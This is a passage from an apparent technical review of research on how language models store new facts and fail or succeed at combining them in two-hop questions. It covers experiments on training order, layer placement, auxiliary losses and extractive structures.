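| Mixed | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 51.3 | 74.7 |

After two-stage training, accuracy falls steadily from the first attribute to the fifth. Blood type has few possible values, so guessing helps. Llama still completed about 97% of the biographies correctly after either kind of training, so forgetting cannot explain its gap between two-stage and mixed training. Forgetting may explain a little of the gap in Pythia, an older model, because the question stage lowered its accuracy on the biographies from 99.8% to 88.7%. Pythia scored 10.5% after two-stage training and 48.9% after mixed training.

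To look for the difference inside the model, the researchers compared its hidden state just before the answer in a biography with its hidden state at the end of a question about the same fact. For the job attribute in Llama, the two states were similar for 76% of people after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. These figures add little to the accuracy scores, which were 74.5% and 19.1%. The researchers had also chosen the dimensions for the comparison partly to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

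In a second, more informative test, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the hidden state at the end of a question, then applied it to the hidden states from the biographies. In the two-stage model, the classifier could read many facts from the biography states but not from the question states. So the model still held these facts in a form the classifier could read, but the question did not trigger their recall. The researchers call this causal evidence, which overstates the result because they only read the hidden states and did not patch them.

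The length of the preceding text seems to matter more than whether it is a statement or a question. When the researchers cut the biography down to the name and the sentence about the job, the classifier's accuracy on the two kinds of text differed by less than 10 percentage points, even in the two-stage model. In a related test, classifiers predicting the job from the shortened biography reached 81.6% of the accuracy achieved with the full biography when the model had mixed training, but only 47.8% when it had two-stage training. The two-stage model relied more on the earlier sentences, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models had.

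Mixing changes this because the same weights have to work for both kinds of text at once. A question contains only the name and the relation, so a solution that also uses the rest of the biography fails on questions. The researchers measured this by comparing gradients, which show how each example would change the hidden state. For facts that the mixed model recalled correctly, the gradients from the biography and the question pointed in nearly the same direction throughout training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 1. In two-stage training, they diverged during the first stage, and their similarity rose when the questions began but stayed below 0.7. Mixing also increased the number of weights that both kinds of text changed substantially. In Llama, there were about 470,000 such weights, compared with 380,000 in two-stage training.

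Two-stage training can succeed if the first stage leaves out the wording of the relation. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise 100 invented facts for each of five relations as bare pairs of names, with a meaningless token between them in place of the relation. After 20 epochs it correctly answered 36% of ordinary prompts about the facts. One further epoch, on 50 of the facts for each relation and a single ordinary prompt, raised accuracy on the other facts to 76%. Longer memorisation helped; for facts about authors, extending the first stage from 3 epochs to 20 raised accuracy on new wordings after the second stage from 35% to 98%.

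This result probably doesn't contradict the biography experiments. In a bare pair, the answer follows the name and one token that stands for the relation, so the model has no earlier sentences to attach the fact to. The second stage only has to teach the model that an ordinary question means the same as the token. If this explanation is right, two-stage training fails on biographies because the first stage links the fact to the sentences before it.

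### What paraphrase leaves unrepaired

When the training text states facts in varied wording and order, a model learns to link a name to its attributes and can answer direct questions it has never seen. This variation helps much less with two-hop questions, which require a second fact. In a synthetic experiment in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), rewording the paragraphs that state single facts raised accuracy on unseen two-hop questions from 34% to 37%, and rewording the two-hop training examples had no effect. When both facts are new, models have failed on two-hop questions even after training on 30 paraphrases of each fact.

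More extensive rewriting may do better. *SPA* (2026) describes prompting a language model to write varied training text. In one comparison, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 60.91% to 86.64%, and the paper also reports strong gains on multi-hop questions. But such text can go beyond paraphrase. If it connects two facts from the source, the model can learn the connection directly, as models did from the added conclusions in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues.

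Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured how often newer models still fail to generalise after training on plain paraphrases. Shi used LoRA to change a fact the model already knew, such as a person's citizenship, by training on one sentence and six paraphrases. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B then recalled the new fact 97% to 100% of the time. But when the new fact was the first hop, as in a question about the head of state of the person's country, all three answered only about 30% correctly, compared with 51% to 54% on the same questions with their original facts. When the new fact was the last hop, so that the answer was the word they had trained on, they scored 81% to 89%.

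Two richer kinds of training text barely changed this. Training on practice questions written by another language model gave scores of 27% to 34% on the questions where the new fact came first. Adding a description to the new entity each time it appeared, as in "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota", gave 36% or 37%.

Shi also examined the hidden state at the end of the phrase that stands for the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. If the model had fully learned that the person is now Japanese, this state should resemble the one it forms for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B did not bring the two states closer. At layer 24 of 28, the distance between them was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after, and in 62% of the questions the phrase's state was still no closer to the new entity than to the old one. The model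 had learned to output "Japan" when asked for the country, but it did not represent the country as Japan when the question went on to ask something else. Because these facts replaced older ones, part of the failure may come from competition with the old answer, which would not occur with a fact about an invented person.

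## Two new facts that a model cannot join

Shi's models answered about 30% of two-hop questions correctly when fine-tuning had changed the first fact and they knew the second from pretraining. When both facts are new, models do even worse. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models pairs of new facts, and none could join them without chain of thought.

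### An experiment with invented couples

The training data describe 693 chains of three names. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The test question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Every name is a single token for Llama 3, so long names, which made reversals much harder, can't explain its failure.

For 450 of the chains, Balesni and colleagues trained the models on both single facts and on the two-hop question, answered both directly and with chain of thought ("The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing"). These examples reward the models for learning to join facts. For the other 243 chains, the models trained only on the single facts, and the two-hop questions were kept for the test. The researchers wrote every question and answer in 30 ways, which gave 68,580 training examples.

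Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were each fine-tuned on the data for one pass. All four then answered the single-fact questions almost perfectly, and they did well on the test questions when they wrote out their reasoning (chain of thought). Without it, they scored at chance level on the test questions, even with 20 worked examples in the prompt.

Balesni and colleagues also compared Llama's and Qwen's loss on the right city with their loss on a city taken from another test question. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training, so the models had not begun to favour the right city. In further runs with Llama, removing the chain-of-thought examples or all the two-hop examples from the training data worsened the chain-of-thought answers and left the direct answers at chance.

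The success with chain of thought narrows the possible explanations because it shows that these models could recall a fact from the name alone, which models trained on one biography per person often could not do. They linked "Russ's spouse" to Hay, and once they had written "Hay", they recalled Showing. They failed only when they had to do both steps in a single pass through the layers.

The training data may still have contained too few joined facts for the models to learn this. Each bridge entity appears in two single facts and at most one joined fact, and research on grokking has found that the ratio of inferred (joined) to atomic (single) facts matters.

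### Storing the facts in the right order

The model may fail partly because it stores the facts in the wrong order across its layers. It has to retrieve Hay before it reaches the layers that store Hay's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be around 50%.

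They also tested the idea directly by training Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, in three stages:

1. They trained layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, with the other layers frozen.
2. They trained layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, again with the other layers frozen.
3. They trained all the layers on the two-hop questions.

They went through the three stages twice to limit how much the model forgot between stages. A control run used the same stages but trained all the layers each time. Training in stages lowered accuracy on single facts and on questions answered with chain of thought, though not to zero. Training only some layers in each stage slightly reduced the loss on direct two-hop answers, but the loss stayed close to chance.

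This is good evidence that the wrong order is not the only obstacle, though order may still matter. The second stage trains layers 12 to 24 to produce "Showing" when the question contains the word "Hay". In the two-hop question, these layers have to respond to "Russ's spouse" instead, which the second stage doesn't train them to do. The third stage also updated every layer, so it may have partly undone the arrangement.

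Models may not work through the two hops in layer order. According to Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the final answer can become readable in the hidden states earlier than the bridge entity. But being able to read the answer there doesn't show that the model computed it from the bridge entity.

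### Training the model to represent the bridge entity

Ordinary training on a two-hop question depends only on the final answer. A model can therefore lower its loss by memorising that Russ goes with Showing, without ever representing Hay. Balesni and colleagues added a second loss to reward the intermediate step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss on the text and $c$ sets the weight of the addition. They applied $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ to the hidden state $h$ after layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "Russ's spouse". They tried two versions:

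$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\log p_{\text{lens}}(\text{Hay} \mid h) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\cos(e_{\text{Hay}},\, h).$$

The version on the left uses the logit lens and rewards a state from which the model could output "Hay". The version on the right pushes the state towards $e_{\text{Hay}}$, the embedding the model starts with when "Hay" is in its input.

Neither version improved direct answers. The models learned the extra task on the training questions but did not generalise to the test questions. On the test questions, the logit-lens loss was about 10 (0 is perfect) and the cosine similarity was about 0.2 (1 is perfect), both close to chance.

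The result weakens the idea that models would join new facts if training rewarded them for finding the bridge entity on other questions. It can't show whether representing the bridge entity well would have been enough for them to join the facts, because the models never did so on the test questions. A model can answer that Russ is married to Hay, but by these two measures it does not represent Hay at layer 10 when "Russ's spouse" is part of a longer question. Balesni and colleagues also note that neither loss requires the later layers to use the bridge entity for a second lookup.

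Shi later applied both losses to changed facts whose bridge entity the model knew from pretraining. On 213 two-hop questions, accuracy was 26% to 30% with the logit-lens loss and 15% to 26% with the embedding loss, no better than the 30% from plain fine-tuning.

### Conditions in which the facts do join

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document, with the marriage stated before the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learns from such a document to predict Showing directly from Russ's name, because the city follows his name in the text. If so, the model recalls this third association and does not need to join the two facts.

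Adding sentences about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding ten reduced it to chance. Even then, the loss was lower for the correct city than for random cities, which Balesni and colleagues take as a sign of some two-hop reasoning. But a model that had only learned which cities appear in the same document as Russ would also have a lower loss for the correct city than for a random one.

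Llama also beat chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples. The model doesn't have to recall either fact from its weights here, because "Hay" is in the prompt and the model can attend to both sentences.

The most informative success combined one new fact with one from pretraining. The design follows earlier research on extractive structures, the parts of a model that read facts out. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 small datasets of about 20 facts each, linking invented people to real things. One such fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model had already learned many facts about Scala in pretraining, such as that Martin Odersky created it. The researchers then asked the model who created Nadia's favourite language or what year it was released.

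The fine-tuned models recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. Without chain of thought, they answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, and their loss was well below the loss for random answers. They therefore joined the facts in at most about three in ten of the questions whose second fact they knew. But they can't have memorised the answers, because Nadia is invented and the training data contained no two-hop questions. In preliminary experiments, differences in learning rate, number of epochs and paraphrasing did not explain why models could sometimes join a new fact to an old one but failed to join two new ones.

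### The bridge entity as output and as input

Balesni and colleagues propose that the model learns Hay in two forms that don't match. When it trains on "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to form a state that makes "Hay" the next word. When it trains on "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to find the city from the state it forms after reading "Hay". To answer the two-hop question directly, the model has to use the output of the marriage lookup as the input to the birthplace lookup, but a state suited to producing the word "Hay" may not work for looking up Hay's birthplace.

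The table compares what this hypothesis predicts for direct answers with what happened.

| Condition | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts new, in separate documents | Failure | Chance |
| Marriages in lower layers than birthplaces | Failure, because the two forms of Hay still differ | Close to chance |
| Extra loss for the bridge entity | Success if the model forms Hay as an input | No gain, but the model did not form Hay on test questions |
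| Both facts in one training document | Success through a direct link from Russ to Showing | Above chance |
| Both facts in the prompt | Success, because Hay is already an input | Above chance |
| A new fact followed by an old one | Failure, unless pretraining has connected the two forms | About 20% |

The hypothesis also explains why chain of thought succeeds, since writing "Hay" turns it from an output into an input. But it doesn't explain the last row by itself, because fine-tuning taught Scala only as an output, just as it taught Hay in the sentence about Russ. It would also have to assume that pretraining had already connected the two forms of Scala. Balesni and colleagues left this question open. They add that a general difference between pretrained and fine-tuned facts wouldn't explain the result either, because here the model combines one fact of each kind.

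Shi tested the mismatch more directly, for bridge entities that the model already knew. Suppose fine-tuning has changed a person's citizenship to Japan, and the question asks for the head of state of the person's country. Shi took the hidden state that the original model forms for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan" and copied it to the end of the phrase that stands for the country. This alone raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. Copying in the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the second lookup worked but lacked a suitable input.

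Shi then used this state as a training target. For each new fact, an added loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}$$

pulls $h_t$, the state for "the country of citizenship of" the person at layer $t$, towards $e_t$, the original model's state for "Japan" at the same layer. A similar loss holds the states for other people in place. Accuracy on the 213 questions rose from 30% to between 62% and 71% in the three models. Shi applied the loss to the very facts that the questions needed, whereas Balesni and colleagues had applied theirs to some couples and hoped that it would carry over to others. The two results are therefore compatible.

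This strongly supports the mismatch when the bridge entity and the second fact are both old. It does not show what happens with a person like Hay, whose birthplace the model also learned only in fine-tuning.

### Whether pretraining connects the two forms

Lin and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to connect an entity it outputs with the same entity when it appears as input. They first reproduced the failure in a small GPT-2-style model trained from scratch on single facts. In terms of the earlier example, they took the state from which the model outputs "Hay" when asked about Russ and copied it into the position of "Hay" in the question about Hay's birthplace. The model never produced "Showing", so it did not treat "Hay" as an output as equivalent to "Hay" as an input.

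They then added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, the same identity bridge Ma and colleagues used for reversals. To explain why this helps, they analysed a similar one-layer model and made the same argument about the nuclear norm. Without identity examples, a direct link from Russ to Showing would only increase the norm, so training leaves it at zero. With them, the link reduces the norm, so the model forms it. Lin and colleagues prove that, with one relation per hop and enough entities, this model answers every two-hop question correctly with the identity examples and fails without them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) reaches a similar result in another simplified setting. Without identity examples, an entity's representation as an output stays nearly orthogonal to its representation as an input, and the model can't join the facts.

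The one-layer model answers through a direct link between Russ and Showing, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut, and never looks up Hay's birthplace. They found signs of the same shortcut in pretrained models after fine-tuning on single facts. When they left out the first relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of" instead of a question about the novel's author, the author's birthplace still became more probable. The increase was large for questions the models had learned to answer and slight for those they still got wrong.

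The identity bridge worked almost perfectly when each subject had one first-hop relation, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tried it on a denser set of facts, with 20 for each of 200 entities, and the model did not generalise to any two-hop questions.

Lin and colleagues show that a pretrained model can repeat a word from its prompt, and they take this as evidence that pretraining supplies an identity bridge. This ability doesn't explain the contrast between Scala and Hay. Llama 3 can surely repeat "Hay" too, and fine-tuning trained it to, since the answer to the question about Hay's birthplace is "Hay was born in Showing". Attention can copy a word from the prompt without connecting the two forms inside the model. If pretraining does connect them for Scala, it probably does more than teach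 the model to copy.

### Facts that the model has used as a second step

Another explanation is that the model needs practice using the second fact as a second step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions that used 95% of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact came from this 95%, even if the first did not. It always failed when the second fact came from the other 5%, which it had learned only as individual facts.

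These failures arose in the model's upper layers, not in its representation of the bridge entity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced that entity's hidden state with the state for the same entity from a different fact, and late in training the model still gave the right answer. When a model answers a question about Hay's birthplace alone, its lower layers can find "Showing", and the upper layers only have to convert the result into an output. In a two-hop question, the representation of Hay first appears in the middle layers, so the upper layers have to find the birthplace themselves. When the researchers trained only the upper layers on the remaining 5% of facts, supplying the entities and relations as hidden states, accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially.

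They also measured how closely the two forms of an entity match. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's state after layer 5 and its state after layer 1 when given as an input was about 0. They then trained a looped model, which passes its states through the same four layers twice and therefore has to use similar forms in both passes. The similarity rose to 0.81, and the model correctly answered 84% of questions in which neither fact had appeared in a two-hop training example. So it seems a model can get round the mismatch either by representing an entity in the same form at both depths or by learning the second fact again in the upper layers. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* suggests that ordinary transformers do the latter. Its capacity measurements suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only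 once if it uses chain of thought.

Venuto and Venuto changed the training data instead of the model. They repeated each single fact with a meaningless token in front, which moved its entity and relation to the positions where the model does the second step of a two-hop question. The model then answered two-hop questions about facts that had never appeared in two-hop examples. This worked only if the two-hop examples stayed in the training data and the facts used in them also appeared in the new format. The method is easy to apply to fixed three-token questions, but ordinary sentences have no such fixed positions.

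Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar failure with facts in natural language. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, with a friend and an enemy added for each person. After fine-tuning, the models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about one group of people, but only 1% of two-hop questions, such as when a person's friend was born. For a second group, the researchers added two-hop statements to the pretraining data in eight combinations of formats. Accuracy on two-hop questions about people in this group who were left out of the fine-tuning reached 76%. For the first group, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2%, whatever the format.

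The 76% accuracy may partly reflect recall, because the added text states two-hop facts about these people without naming the friend. Accuracy on three-hop questions was 1% or 2% for these people too, so the models had not learned a general way of joining facts. When the added text always named the friend, two-hop accuracy was 2%. Having all three items in one passage is therefore not enough, and the same-document result of Balesni and colleagues looks less general. Each friend also had a full biography, so a bridge entity doesn't become usable just by appearing in more facts than Hay does.

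Karmim and colleagues conclude that people must appear in two-hop contexts during pretraining before a model can join facts about them. This is too strong for the person in the question, because Nadia never appeared in such a context, yet her favourite language can lead the model to Martin Odersky. In their data, people without two-hop statements had friends and enemies only in their own group, so neither fact had ever been part of a two-hop statement. Their results therefore fit the narrower claim that the second fact needs this exposure. That claim would explain Nadia's case, because pretraining text probably refers to Scala in many indirect ways before mentioning its creator, and the model may have learned to use the fact of who created Scala as a second step.

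If this is right, a model should do worse when the old fact comes first and the new one second. Shi's scores of 81% to 89% when the changed fact came second seem to contradict this. But Shi trained a separate LoRA for each edit, which may encourage a model to give the new answer too often. After plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B still got right only 42% of the facts it had known about other subjects of the same relation. So some of the high two-hop scores could come from the model repeating the trained word without using the bridge entity.

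## The parts of a model that read facts out

Nothing in Balesni and colleagues' training data showed the model how to get from Nadia to the creator of her favourite language, yet it sometimes succeeded. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, argue that a model can use a new fact in this way because pretraining has already built the parts that read it out. In their example, a model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" completes "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". They divide the work among three groups of parts, where a part is a feed-forward layer or an attention head at a particular token:

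- Informative parts store the new fact. Fine-tuning changes their weights so that "John Doe" leads to "Tokyo".
- Upstream parts process the question and produce the input that calls up the fact, here a representation of John Doe.
- Downstream parts turn the result, Tokyo, into the answer, "Japanese".

Feng and colleagues call these parts together an extractive structure. Only the informative parts need to change during fine-tuning, but the other two groups have to match how the fact is stored. Fine-tuning doesn't ensure this match, because it only makes "Tokyo" more probable after "John Doe lives in", which it can do by changing weights in many places.

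Feng and colleagues point out that such weight changes often have low rank. In the simplest case, the change to a matrix is $\Delta W = uv^{\top}$, so the output for an input $x$ changes by

$$\Delta W x = u\,(v^{\top}x).$$

If $x$ has no component along $v$, the output doesn't change. The model therefore recalls the new fact only if its earlier parts turn the question into an input similar to the one in training. The later parts must also be able to use $u$ for the model to answer correctly.

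### Where a new fact has to be stored

To locate the parts, Feng and colleagues compare the original model with the fine-tuned one. Let $R$ be the log-probability that the original model assigns to the right answer to a two-hop question. For a part $C$ with input $z_C$, output $y_C = f_C(z_C, W_C)$ and weights $W_C$, two of their scores are

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R, \qquad D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R,$$

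where primes mark values from the fine-tuned model. For $I_C$, they give the original model the new weights of one part only. If the answer becomes more probable, that part stores the fact. For $D_C$, they keep the part's old weights but give it the input it receives after fine-tuning, which shows whether it can already process the new fact. A third score identifies upstream parts by measuring how much more the answer depends on a part once the layers above it have their new weights. In practice, they approximate all three scores with gradients.

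OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, was fine-tuned on two sets of 20 facts about invented people. In the first set, the new fact was the first hop, as with John Doe's city. In the second set, it was the second hop. For example, the model learned "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and had to complete "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple is". In both cases, the scores pointed to two lookups in sequence, the first mainly in the lower and middle feed-forward layers, at the tokens of the name or landmark, and the second in the upper layers, at the last token.

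If the model answers this way, where fine-tuning stores a fact should determine how the model can use it. Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing either the first 24 layers or the last 8 during fine-tuning. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among the 20 candidates, where 0 is best and guessing gives about 9.5.

| Layers free to change | New fact is first hop: recall | New fact is first hop: two-hop question | New fact is second hop: recall | New fact is second hop: two-hop question |
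|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Last 8 only | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| First 24 only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly whichever layers it had to store them in. But it could hardly use a fact stored in the last 8 layers as a first hop, probably because too few layers remained above it for the second lookup, and it could hardly use a fact stored in the first 24 layers as a second hop. This qualifies Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can succeed at almost any layer, because the choice of layer barely affected recall but greatly affected whether the model could draw inferences from the fact.

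*Dynamic Weight Grafting* supports the distinction with a different method, inserting selected fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model. It describes two routes for retrieving fine-tuned facts, one at the tokens of the entity's name and the other at the last token. One route is sometimes enough, but in other cases the model needs both.

### How training builds the parts

Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to read facts out when it trains on an implication of a fact it has already stored. It can lower its loss either by memorising the implication or by learning to retrieve the stored fact and convert it into the implication. Learning to retrieve and convert the fact builds upstream and downstream parts that fit the way earlier training stored it. If the model trains on the implication first, it has no stored fact to retrieve, so it can only memorise the implication.

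The proposal predicts that the order of the training data matters. To test this, Feng and colleagues assigned an animal to each of 20 cities, such as the tiger to Tokyo, and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If "John Doe dax Tokyo" is true, so is "John Doe wug the tiger". No training sentence states directly that Tokyo goes with the tiger. They trained OLMo on the facts and implications for 80 people, eight times each, in one of three orders: facts first, implications first, or both mixed together. They then fine-tuned each version on only the "dax" facts for 20 new people and tested it on the "wug" implications for those people.

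All three versions learned the original facts and implications, but the one trained on the implications first did much worse than the other two on implications about new people. Since the training data were the same, the difference must come from what the model had already learned when it reached each example.

The implications-first version still improved slightly on the new people, and Feng and colleagues suspect a second mechanism they haven't identified. The effect was also weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. At some learning rates and training lengths, the facts-first and implications-first versions gave similar results, both better than chance.

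Their second test tried to move the newly built parts from one model to another. Let $W_F$ be the weights after training on the 80 facts, and $W_{F,\text{impl}}$ the weights after further training on their implications. The difference between them should contain the step from a city to its animal, but not who goes with which city. Feng and colleagues trained another copy on facts $F'$, which assigned the same people to different cities, and added the difference to its weights:

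$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,\text{impl}} - W_F).$$

This copy had never been trained on implications. Adding the weight difference to it improved the average rank of the right animals under the new assignment from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, adding the change produced by training the original model on the implications alone gave an average rank of 8.38. So the order of training affected what the weight difference contained, as the proposal predicts.

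The difference also carried over some memorised answers, as shown by the average rank of 3.30 for animals that had been right under the old assignment. This problem was worse in the other models, where even in the best settings the old, now wrong, animals ranked above the right ones, at 2.5 versus 3.7 in Llama, 2.9 versus 4.6 in Qwen and 1.7 versus 5.2 in Gemma. The transfer is therefore convincing in OLMo and only partial elsewhere.

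### Joining new facts to old ones

This account explains how a model fine-tuned on the fact that Nadia's favourite language is Scala can name the language's creator, Martin Odersky. Fine-tuning stores "Scala" in the lower and middle layers, among other places, and pretraining has already built the downstream parts that get from Scala to its creator. What fine-tuning stores won't necessarily match what those parts can use, which may be why models answer only some of these questions. The fact learned in pretraining, that Odersky created Scala, may matter too. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but can't use for further inferences in a given task. It finds that how easily a fact can be read out linearly before fine-tuning predicts such inferences better than recall does. Those inferences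 are statistical, whereas the Scala question takes two hops, so the finding may not apply to it directly.

The prediction is less clear when both facts are new. Feng and colleagues never taught a model two facts separately and asked it to combine them. Ordinary fine-tuning stored each of their facts in both the lower and the upper layers, so the layers alone don't explain why Llama couldn't combine the link from Russ to Hay with the link from Hay to Showing. The account predicts this failure only if we also assume that pretraining has to connect the two lookups for each bridge entity. Pretraining has done this for Tokyo, which the model can reach from the name of a temple, but not for Hay.

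The order test doesn't settle whether this assumption is right. The new people in that test came from the same 20 cities as the first 80, so the model had already practised getting from each city to its animal. In Balesni and colleagues' data, the joined examples about other couples gave no practice with the birthplaces needed for the test. Their models should have done better if the downstream parts learn a general method of looking facts up, so the results suggest that these parts learn particular facts. In that case, the account agrees with the claim that a fact needs practice as a second hop.

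The results for OLMo also partly fit the claim about practice. Like the other three models, OLMo did worse when the new fact was the second hop than when it was the first. But its average rank of 1.80 is still much better than guessing, even though it had never practised using the new mayors as a second hop. A loose association between Tokyo and its temple might be enough to explain this, since OLMo only had to rank the right mayor above 19 others.

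In the freezing experiment, OLMo could hardly use facts stored below its last 8 layers as a second hop. This also raises a doubt about Balesni and colleagues' attempt to store two facts in the right order. They trained the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, which, like OLMo, has 32 layers. The birthplaces may therefore have been above the marriages but still too low to be used as the second hop, though the best layers may differ between the two models.

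### Facts behind a meaningless token

The two-stage method of Wu and colleagues trains a model first on facts, with a meaningless token in place of the relation, and then on ordinary questions, which is the order that follows from the account. The second stage needs very little data. After Qwen2.5-1.5B had memorised 100 facts about authors for 20 epochs, Wu and colleagues trained it for 8 epochs on one of those facts with a single prompt. It then answered that prompt correctly for all the other facts and got 76% right with new wordings. One example can't have taught it the other 99 facts, so the second stage must have given it a new way to reach facts it had already stored.

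The new route appears to go through the token. After the first stage, the model gave the right answer a high probability when the prompt contained the name and the token, but almost none when it contained only the name. When Wu and colleagues left out the token and had the model memorise bare pairs, the second stage failed. In the successful runs, the cosine similarity between the hidden state after the token and the state after new wordings of the question rose from 0.58 to 0.71, while the similarity to unrelated prompts stayed at 0.50.

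*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) offers a possible reason why so few examples are enough. In its simplified model, fine-tuning must cover enough of the relation templates through which pretraining encoded the facts, but it doesn't have to revisit every fact. Wu and colleagues' first stage uses only one token per relation, so a single fact may provide all the coverage needed.

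These results agree with the order effect but concern a different part of the structure. In the "dax" experiment, the model learned to convert a city into an animal, a step that comes after the stored fact is recalled. In Wu and colleagues' second stage, it learned an earlier step, turning an ordinary question into an input that retrieves the stored fact. The closest parallel to the order test is in the first version of Wu and colleagues' paper, which reports that facts memorised behind the same token after the second stage also become usable. None of this tests the order that should fail, in which the model learns the questions before any facts.

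Training on the facts first isn't enough either. Allen-Zhu and Li's models memorised the biographies before they were trained on questions, but a short question couldn't produce the input needed to retrieve the facts.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on harder questions. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise who is whose mother, then trained it on the reversed questions for some of the pairs. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 0% to 26%, compared with 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues found no such benefit from training on reversed examples of other facts. Memorising the forward facts first may explain the difference, but the models and training data also differed.

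Their two-hop result is weaker. The model first memorised who the children's mothers were, then learned where the children had studied, and was tested on where a mother's child had studied. Accuracy was 14% after 0, 5, 10 or 15 epochs of the first stage and 36% after 20. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 16% after both 15 and 20 epochs. Wu and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the 50 tokens the model generated, so the model could have named the child first. The result therefore doesn't show that the model combined two new facts without chain of thought.

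### The plateau before a model learns facts

Wu and colleagues started with pretrained models that could already read facts out. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues studied how this ability develops by training an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters from scratch. The training data were biographies of invented people, with shuffled sentences and varied wording. They tested the model on each person with wordings it had never seen for that person, so reciting a biography would not help.

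The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each answer was, such as how often each university appears in the data. Its loss then stayed on a long plateau, at the level expected from these frequencies alone, without information about individual people. It learned which facts belonged to whom only after this plateau, which lasted about $0.43\,N^{0.81}$ steps for $N$ people, or about 3,400 steps for 64,000 people.

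Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model forms its recall circuits during the plateau. To predict a person's university, attention has to carry information from the name to the position just before the answer. Until it does, the error signal from a wrong prediction spreads over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the feed-forward layers at the name, where the model will store the fact. The recall circuits therefore also determine where training stores facts.

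They tested this by restarting training from the same initial weights but replacing the model's attention patterns with those of a partly trained copy. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model learned facts without any plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, attention focused on words that indicate the type of answer, such as "university", and largely ignored the name. These results are strong evidence that attention holds back learning during the plateau. The evidence that attention forms this particular circuit is weaker, since it comes from observing that attention to the name increases over the same period.

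Once formed, the circuits also work for facts about other people. Starting with a smaller group shortened the plateau, and the model could then learn the facts about the rest. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way recalled 94.9% of the facts, whereas a model trained throughout on only 83,000 of them would have scored 63.3% on the full group.

### What fine-tuning does to stored facts

The model also starts to hallucinate about people outside its training data when it begins to learn facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that its loss on such people rose above that of a model that knows only how common each answer is, which means it was too confident in wrong answers. Fine-tuning on new people therefore starts with a model that already hallucinates about them, and training has to correct its confident wrong answers before it can learn the right ones.

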